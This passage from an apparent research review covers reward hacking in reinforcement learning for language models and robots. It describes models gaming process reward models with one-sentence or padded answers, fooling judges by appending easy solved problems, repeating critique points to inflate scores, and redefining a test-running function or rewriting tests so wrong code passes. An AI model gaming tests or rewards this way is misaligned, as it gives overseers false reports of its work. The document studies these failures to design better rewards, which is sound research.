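The padded solution scores highest only under the sum. The average, the worst-step rule and Clip all penalize it, Clip most heavily. But these three rules measure only how few bad steps an attempt contains, and an attempt that does nothing contains none. So the empty sentence scores higher than the honest solution under the average and the worst-step rule, and ties with it under Clip. Delta gives the sentence zero because it ignores the last step, and the sentence is the only step. Adding any second sentence would raise the total to 0.99.

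Rewarding correct answers helps when the steps can add only a limited amount to the total. If a correct answer adds 5 points, the honest solution earns 5.9 under the worst-step rule, and the empty sentence still earns 0.99. Under the sum, the honest solution earns 9.5, but the padded one earns 19.5 even if its answer is wrong. This fits the experiments, in which summed scores ruined training despite a reward for correct answers.

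It also helps only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. On a problem too hard for the model, an honest attempt will probably contain a wrong step. If that step scores 0.1, the attempt earns 0.1 under the worst-step rule, which is again less than the empty sentence earns.

### Training on the PRM alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran almost exactly this case. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The reward came entirely from a PRM, with no check of the answer. They did this with two publicly available PRMs:

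| PRM | What its scores estimate | Reward for an attempt | Reward after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Chance of reaching the right answer | Score of the last step | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | Near zero, at most 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Whether each step is correct | Lowest step score | 1.0 | 0% |

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates. The model had learned to answer every problem with only one sentence, which announced that it would solve the problem step by step. The "Thank you." replies were the same kind of hack but came from a different PRM and training run, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to one scorer. GRPO also can't correct this behavior, because a group of identical attempts provides no training signal.

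The model trained on the Skywork PRM kept writing elaborate solutions, which were nearly always wrong. Tiwari and colleagues wanted to know whether the higher scores came from the mathematics or from the way the model now wrote. They took its solutions to the 2025 problems, which it had not seen in training, and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for the model before training
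- 0.641 after training
- 0.472 after training, with the solutions rephrased

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rest to content. But this does not show that the model got better at solving problems, since it could still solve almost none of the ones it had trained on. It may have learned to write the kind of mathematics that the PRM scores highly.

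These runs show how well a PRM's scores work as a training signal when nothing else constrains the model, but they are a poor guide to how often models would game the scores in ordinary training. The model was small, and nearly all of the AIME's 30 problems a year were too hard for it, so an accuracy of 3 to 4% is about one problem. A stronger model working on easier problems would have honest, high-scoring solutions to learn from, and most developers who train models on mathematics can check the answers. In the experiments with PURE, training on a PRM alone raised accuracy considerably before the hacking began.

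### Judges that explain their scores

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a PRM that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might detect empty or repetitive solutions. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such a PRM in *ScalePRM*. It writes an explanation of what is right or wrong with each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They made its training data without human labels or known answers, by having another model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step.

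The judge then supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. In the most successful simple design, the solver earned 1 if the judge's final verdict was favourable and 0 otherwise. This solver averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for a solver rewarded for matching the known answers. The result is surprising because the judge did not have the answers. Some of the tests are small, but the solver trained with the judge scored higher on all six. The judge's written explanations seem to have mattered more than its marks for each step. Rahman and colleagues also tried a judge that marked the steps without written explanations. On three of the tests, the solver trained with that judge averaged 34.0%, compared with 33.5% for a judge that gave only a verdict and 41.1% for the judge that explained its marks.

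All of these judges needed rules about format to keep the solver from gaming them. Without such rules, the solver learned to attempt the given problem and then add an easy one that it could solve. In one example, the question was how many minutes a woman's walk takes, and the correct answer was 204. The solver answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and wrote that out twice. The judge gave the response full marks. Training rewards rose to the maximum while accuracy on the tests dropped to nearly zero.

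Models learned to fool the two judges that marked each step within 50 to 100 updates. They didn't fool the judge that gave only a verdict until about update 400. These appear to be single runs, so the difference in timing may not be reliable, but it goes against the idea that a judge is harder to fool if it examines every step. The remedy was a set of rules that a program can enforce, which required a response to contain exactly one answer, in one box, with nothing after it.

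The other hacks appeared when the researchers paid for the marks on individual steps. One reward combined the verdict with the share of steps marked correct:

0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps)

A flawless solution earns 1 at any length, but padding can raise the reward for a failed one. A failed attempt with ten steps, five of them marked correct, earns 0.2. Adding 30 trivial correct steps raises the share of correct steps from 5/10 to 35/40 and the reward to 0.35. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO then reinforces the ones with the most padding.

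The solver learned to split its work into smaller pieces. On a problem about number bases, it used 19 steps at update 80 and 39 steps at update 270, and reached the same correct answer both times. One step in the longer solution stated that a symbol stands for a number in a certain base. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four designs the researchers compared.

The design with the highest accuracy on the three tests, 44.0%, started by giving every step the advantage for the whole attempt. It then set the advantage to zero for steps marked correct in failed attempts and steps marked incorrect in successful ones. The solver could not earn a bonus for each correct step, but without a penalty for the number of steps, its solutions got longer even faster. The judge had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect, so nearly every step in successful attempts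 kept its full credit, including the wrong steps that the rule was supposed to exclude.

The fourth design pushed the solver the other way. Each correct step earned 1/K in a solution with K steps, and each incorrect step lost the same amount. The solver responded by putting its entire solution in a single step, which earned 1/1. This collapse happened because the method subtracts the average step reward from every step before adding them up. Without that subtraction, a flawless solution would total 1 however many steps it had. If the average is 0.05, a flawless solution in 20 steps gets 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0, while a flawless solution in one step gets 0.95. The same bias against long solutions made PURE's solver stop writing blank lines.

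### A critic that repeated itself

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used intermediate scores to train critics rather than models that solve mathematics problems. A critic reads two answers to the same question, writes a critique of both, and picks the better one. With only two choices, it can easily be right for bad reasons. The researchers compared models' critiques with human-written ones and found that leading models often chose the better answer but gave a flawed critique. This was true of 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices.

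They therefore added a reward for the critique. The critic earned 0 for choosing the wrong answer, 1 for choosing the right one, and up to 1 more if its critique was similar enough to the human one. Another language model judged the similarity by listing the main points in each critique and comparing the lists.

The researchers first scored the critic on recall, the share of the human's points that the critic also made. The critic learned to make a great many points, since extra ones didn't lower its score. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which penalizes irrelevant points because it combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's points that match a human one.

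This worked for a while and improved the critic's choices. But with longer training, the critic began repeating identical points. Its responses became very long, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct choices fell. Repetition can raise an F1 score if the judge counts every copy. Suppose the human made two points, and the critic makes one of them plus three irrelevant ones. Its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/2, and its F1 score is 0.33, below the 0.5 that Wang and colleagues required for the extra reward. If it makes the matching point ten times, its precision rises to 10/13 and its F1 score to 0.61.

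The rule that a wrong choice earns nothing did not stop the critic from repeating arguments, because the critic still earned more by repeating them in the comparisons it got right. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the judge to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques. Because the judge is a language model, it may recognise an argument repeated in different words, which the program that looked for repeated text in the PURE experiments could not do.

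## Rewards for measured progress

An agent can also collect reward through repetition when the reward is for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. It earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

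The coding task with ten hidden tests has the same loophole. Suppose an agent breaks a passing test and repairs it ten times. If only gains count, the agent earns 10 × 0.1 = 1 for the repairs, as much as for writing a complete program from scratch. If the reward also subtracts 0.1 for each break, the agent earns 0 for the ten rounds.

### Why round trips earn nothing

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing the policy that is best to learn. One way to reach their answer is to require that no round trip earn anything. Let F(s, s′) be the bonus for going from state s to state s′, and leave out discounting for now. If every round trip adds up to zero, any two routes between the same two states must earn the same total, because the same trip back cancels either of them. Fix a starting state and let Φ(s) be the total earned on the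 way from there to s. Every bonus is then a difference:

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential, which in the coding task could be the share of tests that pass. With a discount γ, the bonus becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so only those two remain. If the reward left out the γ, the terms in between would no longer cancel. At γ = 0.95, a repair that adds 0.1 followed at once by a break that subtracts 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 would give the agent a net gain of 0.005.

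The best policy stays the same if Φ depends only on the state, the bonus and the return use the same γ, and Φ is zero wherever an attempt can end. The last condition, which Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCredit*, is easy to overlook. Under these conditions the bonuses total −Φ(s₀) for every attempt from the same start, so they shift every policy's expected return by the same amount. Even a badly wrong Φ can't change which policy is best, though it can make that policy much harder to find.

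The guarantee also means that any flaw in the original reward remains. If passing the final tests by reading the expected answers from a file earns the most reward before shaping, it still does afterward.

### Progress on a hidden test set

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, apply the same cancellation to learning itself. Their agent earns reward when its own predictions improve, an idea that goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity in 1991. (A model that predicts data better can also compress it further, hence "compression progress".) The state is now the agent's model, with weights θ, and the potential is minus its loss E(θ), which measures how badly it predicts a fixed set of hidden material. The reward for update t is

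rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

The reward is signed, meaning it is negative when an update makes the model worse. Over T updates, the rewards add up to E(θ₀) − E(θ_T), the model's overall improvement.

E is an average over every case that might come up, but a real test has only n cases. Let Δ be the largest gap between the loss on those n cases and the true loss, for any model that training could reach. Mittal and Gupta prove that

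total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

however long training lasts. The test can overstate the first model's loss by at most Δ and understate the last model's by at most Δ, and everything in between cancels.

If training can reach only N different models, and the loss lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

Δ ≤ R × √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

The allowance 2Δ is 1.64 for R = 4.6 (the value in their experiments), 8,000 models, 200 test cases and δ = 0.05. Quadrupling the number of test cases would halve it.

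Mittal and Gupta then broke the assumptions on purpose, using puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another:

| What they changed | Reward earned | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for gains but did not charge for losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| Scored the model on the data it was training on | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Let the model train on the 24 test cases | 2.39 | −1.50 |

The first change lets a model collect reward repeatedly by forgetting and relearning the same material, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. The second removes the fixed potential, because a model can improve on the data it is currently using without improving on anything else. In the last case, the model memorised the test and got worse at everything outside it.

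A model can even overfit a test it never sees. In another experiment, an attacker saw only its scores on a 200-case test and used 8,000 of them to choose its updates. In all 20 runs, its reward overstated its true improvement by 3.24, about twice the allowance of 1.64. The theorem still holds, but the formula for Δ assumes a list of models fixed in advance, and an attacker that chooses each model based on earlier scores can reach far more than 8,000 models. Scoring on a fresh subset of cases each time reduced the excess to 1.37, and rounding the scores reduced it to zero. With a test of 3,200 cases or more, the overstatement never exceeded the allowance.

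The signal improved learning only slightly. Mittal and Gupta used it to choose which puzzles a model should practise from 32 kinds, eight of them pure noise. The model then filled in 38.7% of the relevant cells correctly, compared with 37.6% when the puzzles were chosen at random. Rewarding the model for finding material it predicted badly gave 33.8%, because half of its practice went on noise. With the signed signal, 21.9% of practice went on noise, slightly less than the 25% under random choice.

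For a language model, the hardest assumption to meet is the limit on what training can reach. A large neural network may be able to memorise the whole test, which would make Δ so large that the bound is useless. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge this, and add that a hidden test may leave out things a developer cares about, so even a true improvement on it may not be what the developer wanted.

### Progress as a change in the chance of success

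Labelling steps by sampling continuations gives an estimate of how likely a half-finished mathematics solution is to succeed, and this probability can serve as a potential. Let V(s) be the probability of success when some policy μ continues from state s. Without discounting, the reward for a step is the change in V. When the step fully determines the next state, as it does when a model writes text, this change equals the step's advantage under μ.

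In the faulty solution to the fraction problem, a slip in step 5 leads to the answer 7 instead of 14. This solution shows the difference between rewarding the chance of success and rewarding the change in that chance. The table assumes that 13 of 16 continuations also succeeded before the first step.

| Step | Continuations that succeed | Reward if the share itself counts | Reward if the change counts |
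|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 of 16 | 0.88 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 15 of 16 | 0.94 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | −0.88 |
| 6 | 0 of 16 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Total | | 3.50 | −0.81 |

The changes single out step 5, and they add up to the final outcome, 0, minus the chance of success at the start. The shares add up to 3.5 even though the answer is wrong. Each restatement of step 4 would add about 0.94 to the sum of the shares and nothing to the sum of the changes. Gao and colleagues' model was exploiting the first kind of sum when it padded its solutions with empty steps.

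Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, trained on the change. They sampled continuations from μ to estimate each step's advantage, trained a reward model on the estimates, and used its scores in reinforcement learning. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, explain why this is sound. For any policy π, the total advantage that its steps earn under μ equals, on average, π's expected return minus μ's. μ's return is constant, so the policy that maximises the total advantage also maximises the return, even if μ is a poor solver.

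They also prove that this does not hold for the chance of success itself, which researchers call the Q-function when they measure it after an action. They construct a task with returns between 0 and 1 in which the policy that collects the highest total Q-value falls short of the best return by at least a third.

Although any μ gives the right optimum, some give no useful feedback. If μ is strong enough to recover from every mistake, V is always 1 and every step earns 0. If μ never solves the problem, every step also earns 0, except one that completes a solution. Sampling also adds noise. With 16 continuations, a share near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 0.14, so the rewards of 0.06 for steps 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

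A learned reward model adds errors of its own, and Jia and colleagues bound what they can cost. Suppose its predictions have a mean squared error of ε on some set of data, and training finds a policy within ε′ of the best possible score under the model. In a task with H steps, that policy's true return is then at most

2H√(Cε) + ε′

below the best. C is the largest factor by which any policy can visit a step more often than the data did. Gaming enters through C. A solver in training can find steps that the data hardly contained, such as a solution step made of a single emoji, and for those steps C is so large that the bound offers no protection.

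### Does step feedback need fewer examples?

Jia and colleagues also compare how much data the two kinds of feedback require. Imagine two records of the same past attempts, one with the true reward for every step and one with only each attempt's total. A learner with the totals can look for step rewards that add up to them as closely as possible, and then train as if those were the real ones. For a new policy, this adds an error to the estimated return of at most about

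H^(3/2) × √( C × ln(M/δ) / number of attempts )

M is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the recorded policy did.

It is surprising that C concerns only single steps, because step rewards can fit the totals and still be wrong if an overestimate early in an attempt cancels an underestimate later. A new policy might combine the steps differently and expose both errors. Guarding against that seems to require data on whole attempts, and the amount can grow exponentially with H. But if many recorded attempts pass through the same state, they join many beginnings to many endings. What happens after that state does not depend on how the attempt reached it, so the errors can cancel in all of these combinations only if the total error before the state varies little from one beginning to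 the next.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is statistically no harder to learn from than feedback on each step, up to polynomial factors in H, the number of steps. Those factors can be large. In their bound, the number of attempts needed to keep the error below a given level grows with H³, which is 8,000 for a task of 20 steps. Jia and colleagues also note, when discussing training on preferences, that the gain from counting single steps disappears when a language model's state is all the text so far, because the last state then contains the whole attempt. Their result covers only data collected in advance.

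In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a definite gap under other assumptions. The learner must produce a verifier rather than a policy, and the verifier judges chains of reasoning. For chains of n steps, Guo claims that learning from final answers takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The claim requires that at least two of the models under study give the same answers by different reasoning. For solutions to MATH problems, which average 14.3 steps, the predicted ratio is 5.4 and the measured ratio is 4.8.

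Guo's theorem is harder to accept than the measurement. With T examples and a class of models of complexity d, the upper limit on the error from step labels is d × n × ln(T/n)/T, and the lower limit on the error from final answers is d × n × ln(T)/T. These limits differ only in the logarithm and imply a ratio close to 1 when d is large, so the ratio n/ln n does not follow from them alone. Guo puts d at up to the order of a billion for a model with eight billion parameters and concedes that the limits are then uninformative at practical training sizes.

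Even if the separation holds, it does not contradict Jia and colleagues' result, because n/ln n is smaller than the polynomial factors they allow. Neither result concerns gaming, since both assume feedback that is correct apart from random noise.

### Rerunning the checks after every turn

When an agent's task is to change something outside itself, a developer can often measure progress directly. Ma and colleagues trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which programs check whether the agent did what the user asked. Their method, ProCredit, runs these checks after every turn instead of only at the end. The reward for each turn is half the change in the fraction of checks that pass, and a successful attempt receives an additional reward of 1.

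In their example, a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and two other alarms, Gym and Work, switched off:

| Attempt | Checks passed | Score | Advantage from the outcome alone | Advantage from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads the list of alarms and stops | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.78 |
| B moves the alarm and switches off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −0.35 |
| C does everything | 3 of 3 | 1.50 | +1.15 | +1.13 |

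(These advantages use the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of attempts.)

ProCredit then adds a second advantage for each turn. It is the outcome reward plus the reward for all progress from that turn onward, minus the average of this quantity over every turn in the group. In attempt B, reading the list and moving the alarm each get −0.33, switching off Gym gets −0.50, and wrongly declaring the task complete gets the lowest, −0.67. Reading the list gets the same advantage as moving the alarm because all of the progress comes after it.

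Ma and colleagues deliberately break the rule that Φ must be zero at the end. Following it would take back the accumulated progress reward on the last turn and make A's and B's scores equal again. Keeping the final Φ preserves the difference but weakens the guarantee. They prove that every success still outscores every failure, and that the best policies are unchanged if some policy can complete the task every time. AppWorld meets this condition because it is deterministic and has a reference solution for each task.

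When no policy is certain to succeed, the reward can favour the wrong one. Suppose a cautious policy always passes 90% of the checks but never finishes, while a bold one finishes with probability p and otherwise passes none. The cautious policy's expected reward is 0.45 and the bold one's is 1.5p, so training would favour the cautious policy whenever p is below 0.3. A model in training can face much the same problem even on a solvable task, if it has not yet found a reliable way to solve it.

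Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 tasks, with three runs for each method. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Training | 4B | 9B | 35B | 4B, new apps | 9B, new apps | 35B, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 46.5 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| Best outcome-only method | 67.5 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| GRPO with final progress in the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
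| ProCredit | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 53.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |

ProCredit leads in every column, by about four points for the smallest model and by as little as 0.2 for the largest. Larger models fail less often, so rewarding progress helps them less. The method in the third row gives each attempt the same score as ProCredit but doesn't credit turns separately, and it does not reliably beat plain GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewarding progress at the turn where it happens. On ToolSandbox, a second environment, ProCredit beat GRPO by 2.4 to 3.6 points, but the test set has only 21 tasks, so the difference is less than one task.

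Discounting greatly reduced ProCredit's success rates. With γ = 0.95 instead of 1, they fell to 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1% on familiar apps. Under discounting, each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive from later rewards by 5%, whatever the extra turn accomplished. When all attempts in a group succeeded, the shortest nearly always got the most credit per turn, and the models learned to stop too early on harder tasks. Without discounting, a loop neither adds nor removes credit, so ProCredit doesn't directly discourage pointless turns.

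### Progress that a robot's camera can see

A robot task such as moving a cup has no list of checks to rerun, so researchers train a model to estimate progress from video. The labels usually come from successful demonstrations, where a frame 40% of the way through counts as 40% progress. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels only increase with time, so the model's estimate may keep rising while the robot drops the cup, in which case a penalty for lost progress would have no effect.

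They add examples of things going wrong. Nobody can say exactly how much progress remains after a cup falls, but it is clearly less than before the fall and less than after the robot picks the cup up again. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators marked stalls, losses and recoveries in robot recordings drawn from about 100,000 raw records. Training penalises the progress model unless its estimate after a loss is lower than its estimates both before the loss and after the recovery.

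The robot's reward follows the rule of Ng, Harada and Russell exactly. It adds γpₜ₊₁ − pₜ to the reward for completing the task, and the potential is zero at the end. Nie and colleagues compared this reward with the completion reward alone and with two other learned progress rewards on 40 simulated tasks in four groups. The figures are success rates after equal amounts of training.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
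|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

On the Goal tasks, Robometer did ten points worse than using no progress reward, which the theorem allows. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, Event2Reward achieved 60.0% on three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, compared with 23.3% for the completion reward alone. On three object-handling tasks, it achieved 90.0%, compared with 66.7%.

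The labels for losses account for much of the gain. In a separate test on four of the long tasks, adding them to the time labels raised the average success rate over the course of training from 19.6% to 36.7%, while adding judgements of which whole attempt was better instead left it at 19.4%. The progress model was still far from reliable. On recordings in which the robot lost progress and never recovered it, the estimates met the required comparisons 54.5% of the time, up from 41.6% with time labels alone. A model trained further on the comparisons alone did slightly better, at 58.9%, but its estimates within an attempt varied by only 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, too little to guide a robot.

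### Asking people how far along a task is

People can also supply the measure. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, asked participants to rate a robot's progress from 0 to 100, and compared this with an ordinary rating of how well it was doing. They define progress as depending on the state the robot has reached and not on its path there, which is also what a potential requires. In one of their three studies, 36 people watched a robot make tea in five videos, half giving each kind of rating. The average ratings at the last step were:

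| What the robot did | Progress | Ordinary rating |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Stirred without a stirrer | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Stirred without a stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the video in the last row, the robot could not make tea because it had no cup, but its later movements looked fine, so people giving ordinary ratings scored them highly. People rating progress still took the earlier failure into account. They also agreed with one another more closely, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points for that video, compared with 28.3 for ordinary ratings.

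In another study, 40 passers-by steered a robot arm to put a topping on ice cream and then rated their own attempts. All six failed attempts ended with a progress rating below 90, while successful attempts averaged 98.8. When one participant returned the arm to its starting position to try again, the reset was visible in the progress rating.

A progress reward is the difference between two ratings, so it isn't affected if a person always rates ten points too high. Random variation in the ratings is a bigger problem because it could be larger than the change from one step to the next. Yu and colleagues suggest that progress ratings would expose a robot that is rewarded for each cleaning and keeps dirtying the same room to clean it again. They did not test this or train a robot on the ratings, so these studies don't show whether a robot would learn to impress the raters.

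### When the agent can change the measure

Penalising drops in Φ stops an agent from gaining reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing its work, but not from raising Φ without making progress. Suppose a coding agent has four of ten tests passing and rewrites the other six so that they always pass. If ProCredit's rule applied to those tests, the agent would earn 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in one turn and never lose it. Even if a protected copy of the tests set the outcome reward to zero, this attempt would rank first in a group where every honest attempt also failed, so GRPO would reinforce it.

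Setting Φ to zero at the end would cancel the gain from falsifying it, because the agent would lose on the last step whatever it had added. This works only if training counts that loss against the step that falsified Φ. MONA stops multi-step hacks by training each step on its own reward, so the falsifying step would be rewarded for the gain and not penalized for the later loss. Setting Φ to zero also removes the information ProCredit uses to tell one failed attempt from another, so a designer has to choose between keeping that information and protecting against falsification.

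A model can game a measure of progress most easily when it produces that measure itself. Ma and colleagues cite experiments by Yu Wang (2026) in which an agent earned reward for its own predictions. The predictions improved, but the agent's success at the task did not. Ma and colleagues argue that ProCredit avoids this problem because an agent can raise Φ only by changing the state of the environment.

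That helps only as far as the checks describe what the user wants. ProCredit excludes from Φ every check that already passes before the agent starts. If one of those checks confirms that the user's contacts are intact, an agent that deletes them while setting an alarm loses no progress reward. The outcome reward would reflect the damage, but in a group where no attempt succeeds, every attempt gets an outcome reward of zero anyway.

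## Partial credit compared with all-or-nothing rewards

ProCredit measures progress after every turn. But in much of the training on programming problems, the model writes one program and the developer scores it once, so a penalty for lost progress cannot apply. The developer can either reward only programs that pass every test or give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Many researchers expect partial credit to create fewer opportunities for gaming. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

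### The same loophole under two rewards

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. At each of 400 updates, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 16 problems, without writing out any reasoning first. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests. But the model could redefine the function that ran the tests, so a wrong program could earn full marks. Nobody told the model about this loophole or trained it to cheat beforehand.

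The comparison changed only how a program earned the 3 points. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it had to pass every test. Under partial credit, it earned points in proportion to the number of tests it passed. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment in the paper ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as hacking once programs that exploited the loophole outnumbered correct ones.

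Hacking took over slightly later under partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended at nearly the same level. The delay came after the first hack; the model did not take longer to find the loophole. Wong and colleagues call the result inconclusive. With so few runs, a small delay could be due to chance, but a large protective effect would probably have shown up.

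### Why partial credit slows a hack without stopping it

The GRPO formula, which compares each attempt with the others in its group, explains both the delay and the similar endings. Suppose one of 16 programs hacks the tests and scores 1, while the other 15 fail. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the failures score 0 and the hack's advantage is about 3.9. If the failures instead earn partial credit averaging 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the hack's advantage is about 2.3. Points for compiling cancel out if every program compiles. The table extends the calculation to groups with more hacks.

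| Hacks among the 16 programs | Advantage of each hack, all-or-nothing | Advantage of each hack, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Partial credit weakens the push towards the first hack by two-fifths, but that push is still positive and the strongest in the group. An honest program that passes 80% of the tests gets a push of only 1.5. As hacks spread, partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards become almost equivalent.

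Wong and colleagues found a lower average advantage for the first 50 hacks under partial credit, which they attribute to the higher average reward. But a higher average alone would not lower the advantage, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. If all 15 honest programs scored 0.4, the hack's advantage would still be 3.9. It falls only when the honest scores differ from one another, and it falls further when they are closer to full marks.

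Hacking is less likely to take over when more honest programs earn full marks. In another experiment, with the all-or-nothing reward, Wong and colleagues added easier problems, which raised the share the model could solve before training from 20% to 49%. Hacking then took over in 60% of runs instead of all of them. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems barely changed the result, so they did more than delay the hacking. A hack's advantage falls from 1.7 when 3 of the other 15 programs are correct to 1.0 when 7 are. Each correct program gets the same advantage as the hack, so training also reinforces solving the problem.

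### Runs that ended in very long answers

Two runs with partial credit failed in a different way. The model's answers suddenly grew longer until they all hit the length limit. One of these runs used a version of the environment without the loophole, so the long answers were not simply a way of exploiting it.

Wong and colleagues think that, on some hard problems, a long, broken answer got a less negative advantage than some partly correct programs, so training favoured it by comparison. An all-or-nothing reward gives every failed program in a group the same score, so it cannot rank failures wrongly. GRPO also penalises long failures less than short ones, which may have contributed. Wong and colleagues consider this a smaller factor because the same bias applies with the all-or-nothing reward, where they saw no collapse. Two runs are too few to estimate how often partial credit causes the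 collapse.

### Other loopholes and other tests

An experiment with one small model and one loophole cannot show whether partial credit reduces gaming in general. Wong and colleagues caution that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways, and that hacks in practice are more varied and harder to identify. The arithmetic is safer to generalize than the experimental result, because under GRPO a hack that earns full marks always has or ties for the highest advantage in its group, whichever model produces it.

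The loophole also earned full marks under both rewards. The experiment could therefore test whether partial scores draw a model away from a complete hack, but it was poorly suited to finding hacks that partial credit itself creates. Suppose a developer gives 0.2 points to any program that runs but fails a test. A program that only prints a fixed "0" would then earn 0.2 without attempting the problem. If the other 15 programs in its group crash and score 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, the same as a correct program would get in its place.

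The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes sparse rewards as harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. The example fits this view, since the program that prints "0" earns nothing under an all-or-nothing reward unless it passes every test.

*ACE-SQL* (2026) gives weak experimental evidence for the same view. In its system for turning questions into database queries, a retriever first picks the columns the query will need. Rewarding the retriever only for picking exactly the right set of columns improved its score by 2.7 points. A graded reward for covering the right columns and leaving out irrelevant ones improved it by 0.8 points, and the whole system ended 1.5 points below where it had started. The paper suggests that the retriever may have hacked the graded reward by settling for plausible but incomplete sets, or that the frequent graded rewards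 outweighed the sparse reward for writing the query. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Faster early learning, but no higher ceiling

Designers usually adopt partial credit to speed up learning, regardless of its effect on gaming. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards while keeping everything else fixed. They trained three models for 768 updates on about 3,500 programming problems and tested them on 403 others. They also trained one of the models with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation.

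| Model and method | Single program correct: all-or-nothing | Single program correct: partial credit | At least one of 16 correct: all-or-nothing | At least one of 16 correct: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
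| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster under partial credit at first, but the lead disappeared. In every comparison, the chance that at least one of 16 programs was correct ended about two points lower with partial credit than with the all-or-nothing reward. The DeepSeek model learned to solve nearly the same training problems under both rewards, differing on only 97 of 3,521. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after the first 256 updates.

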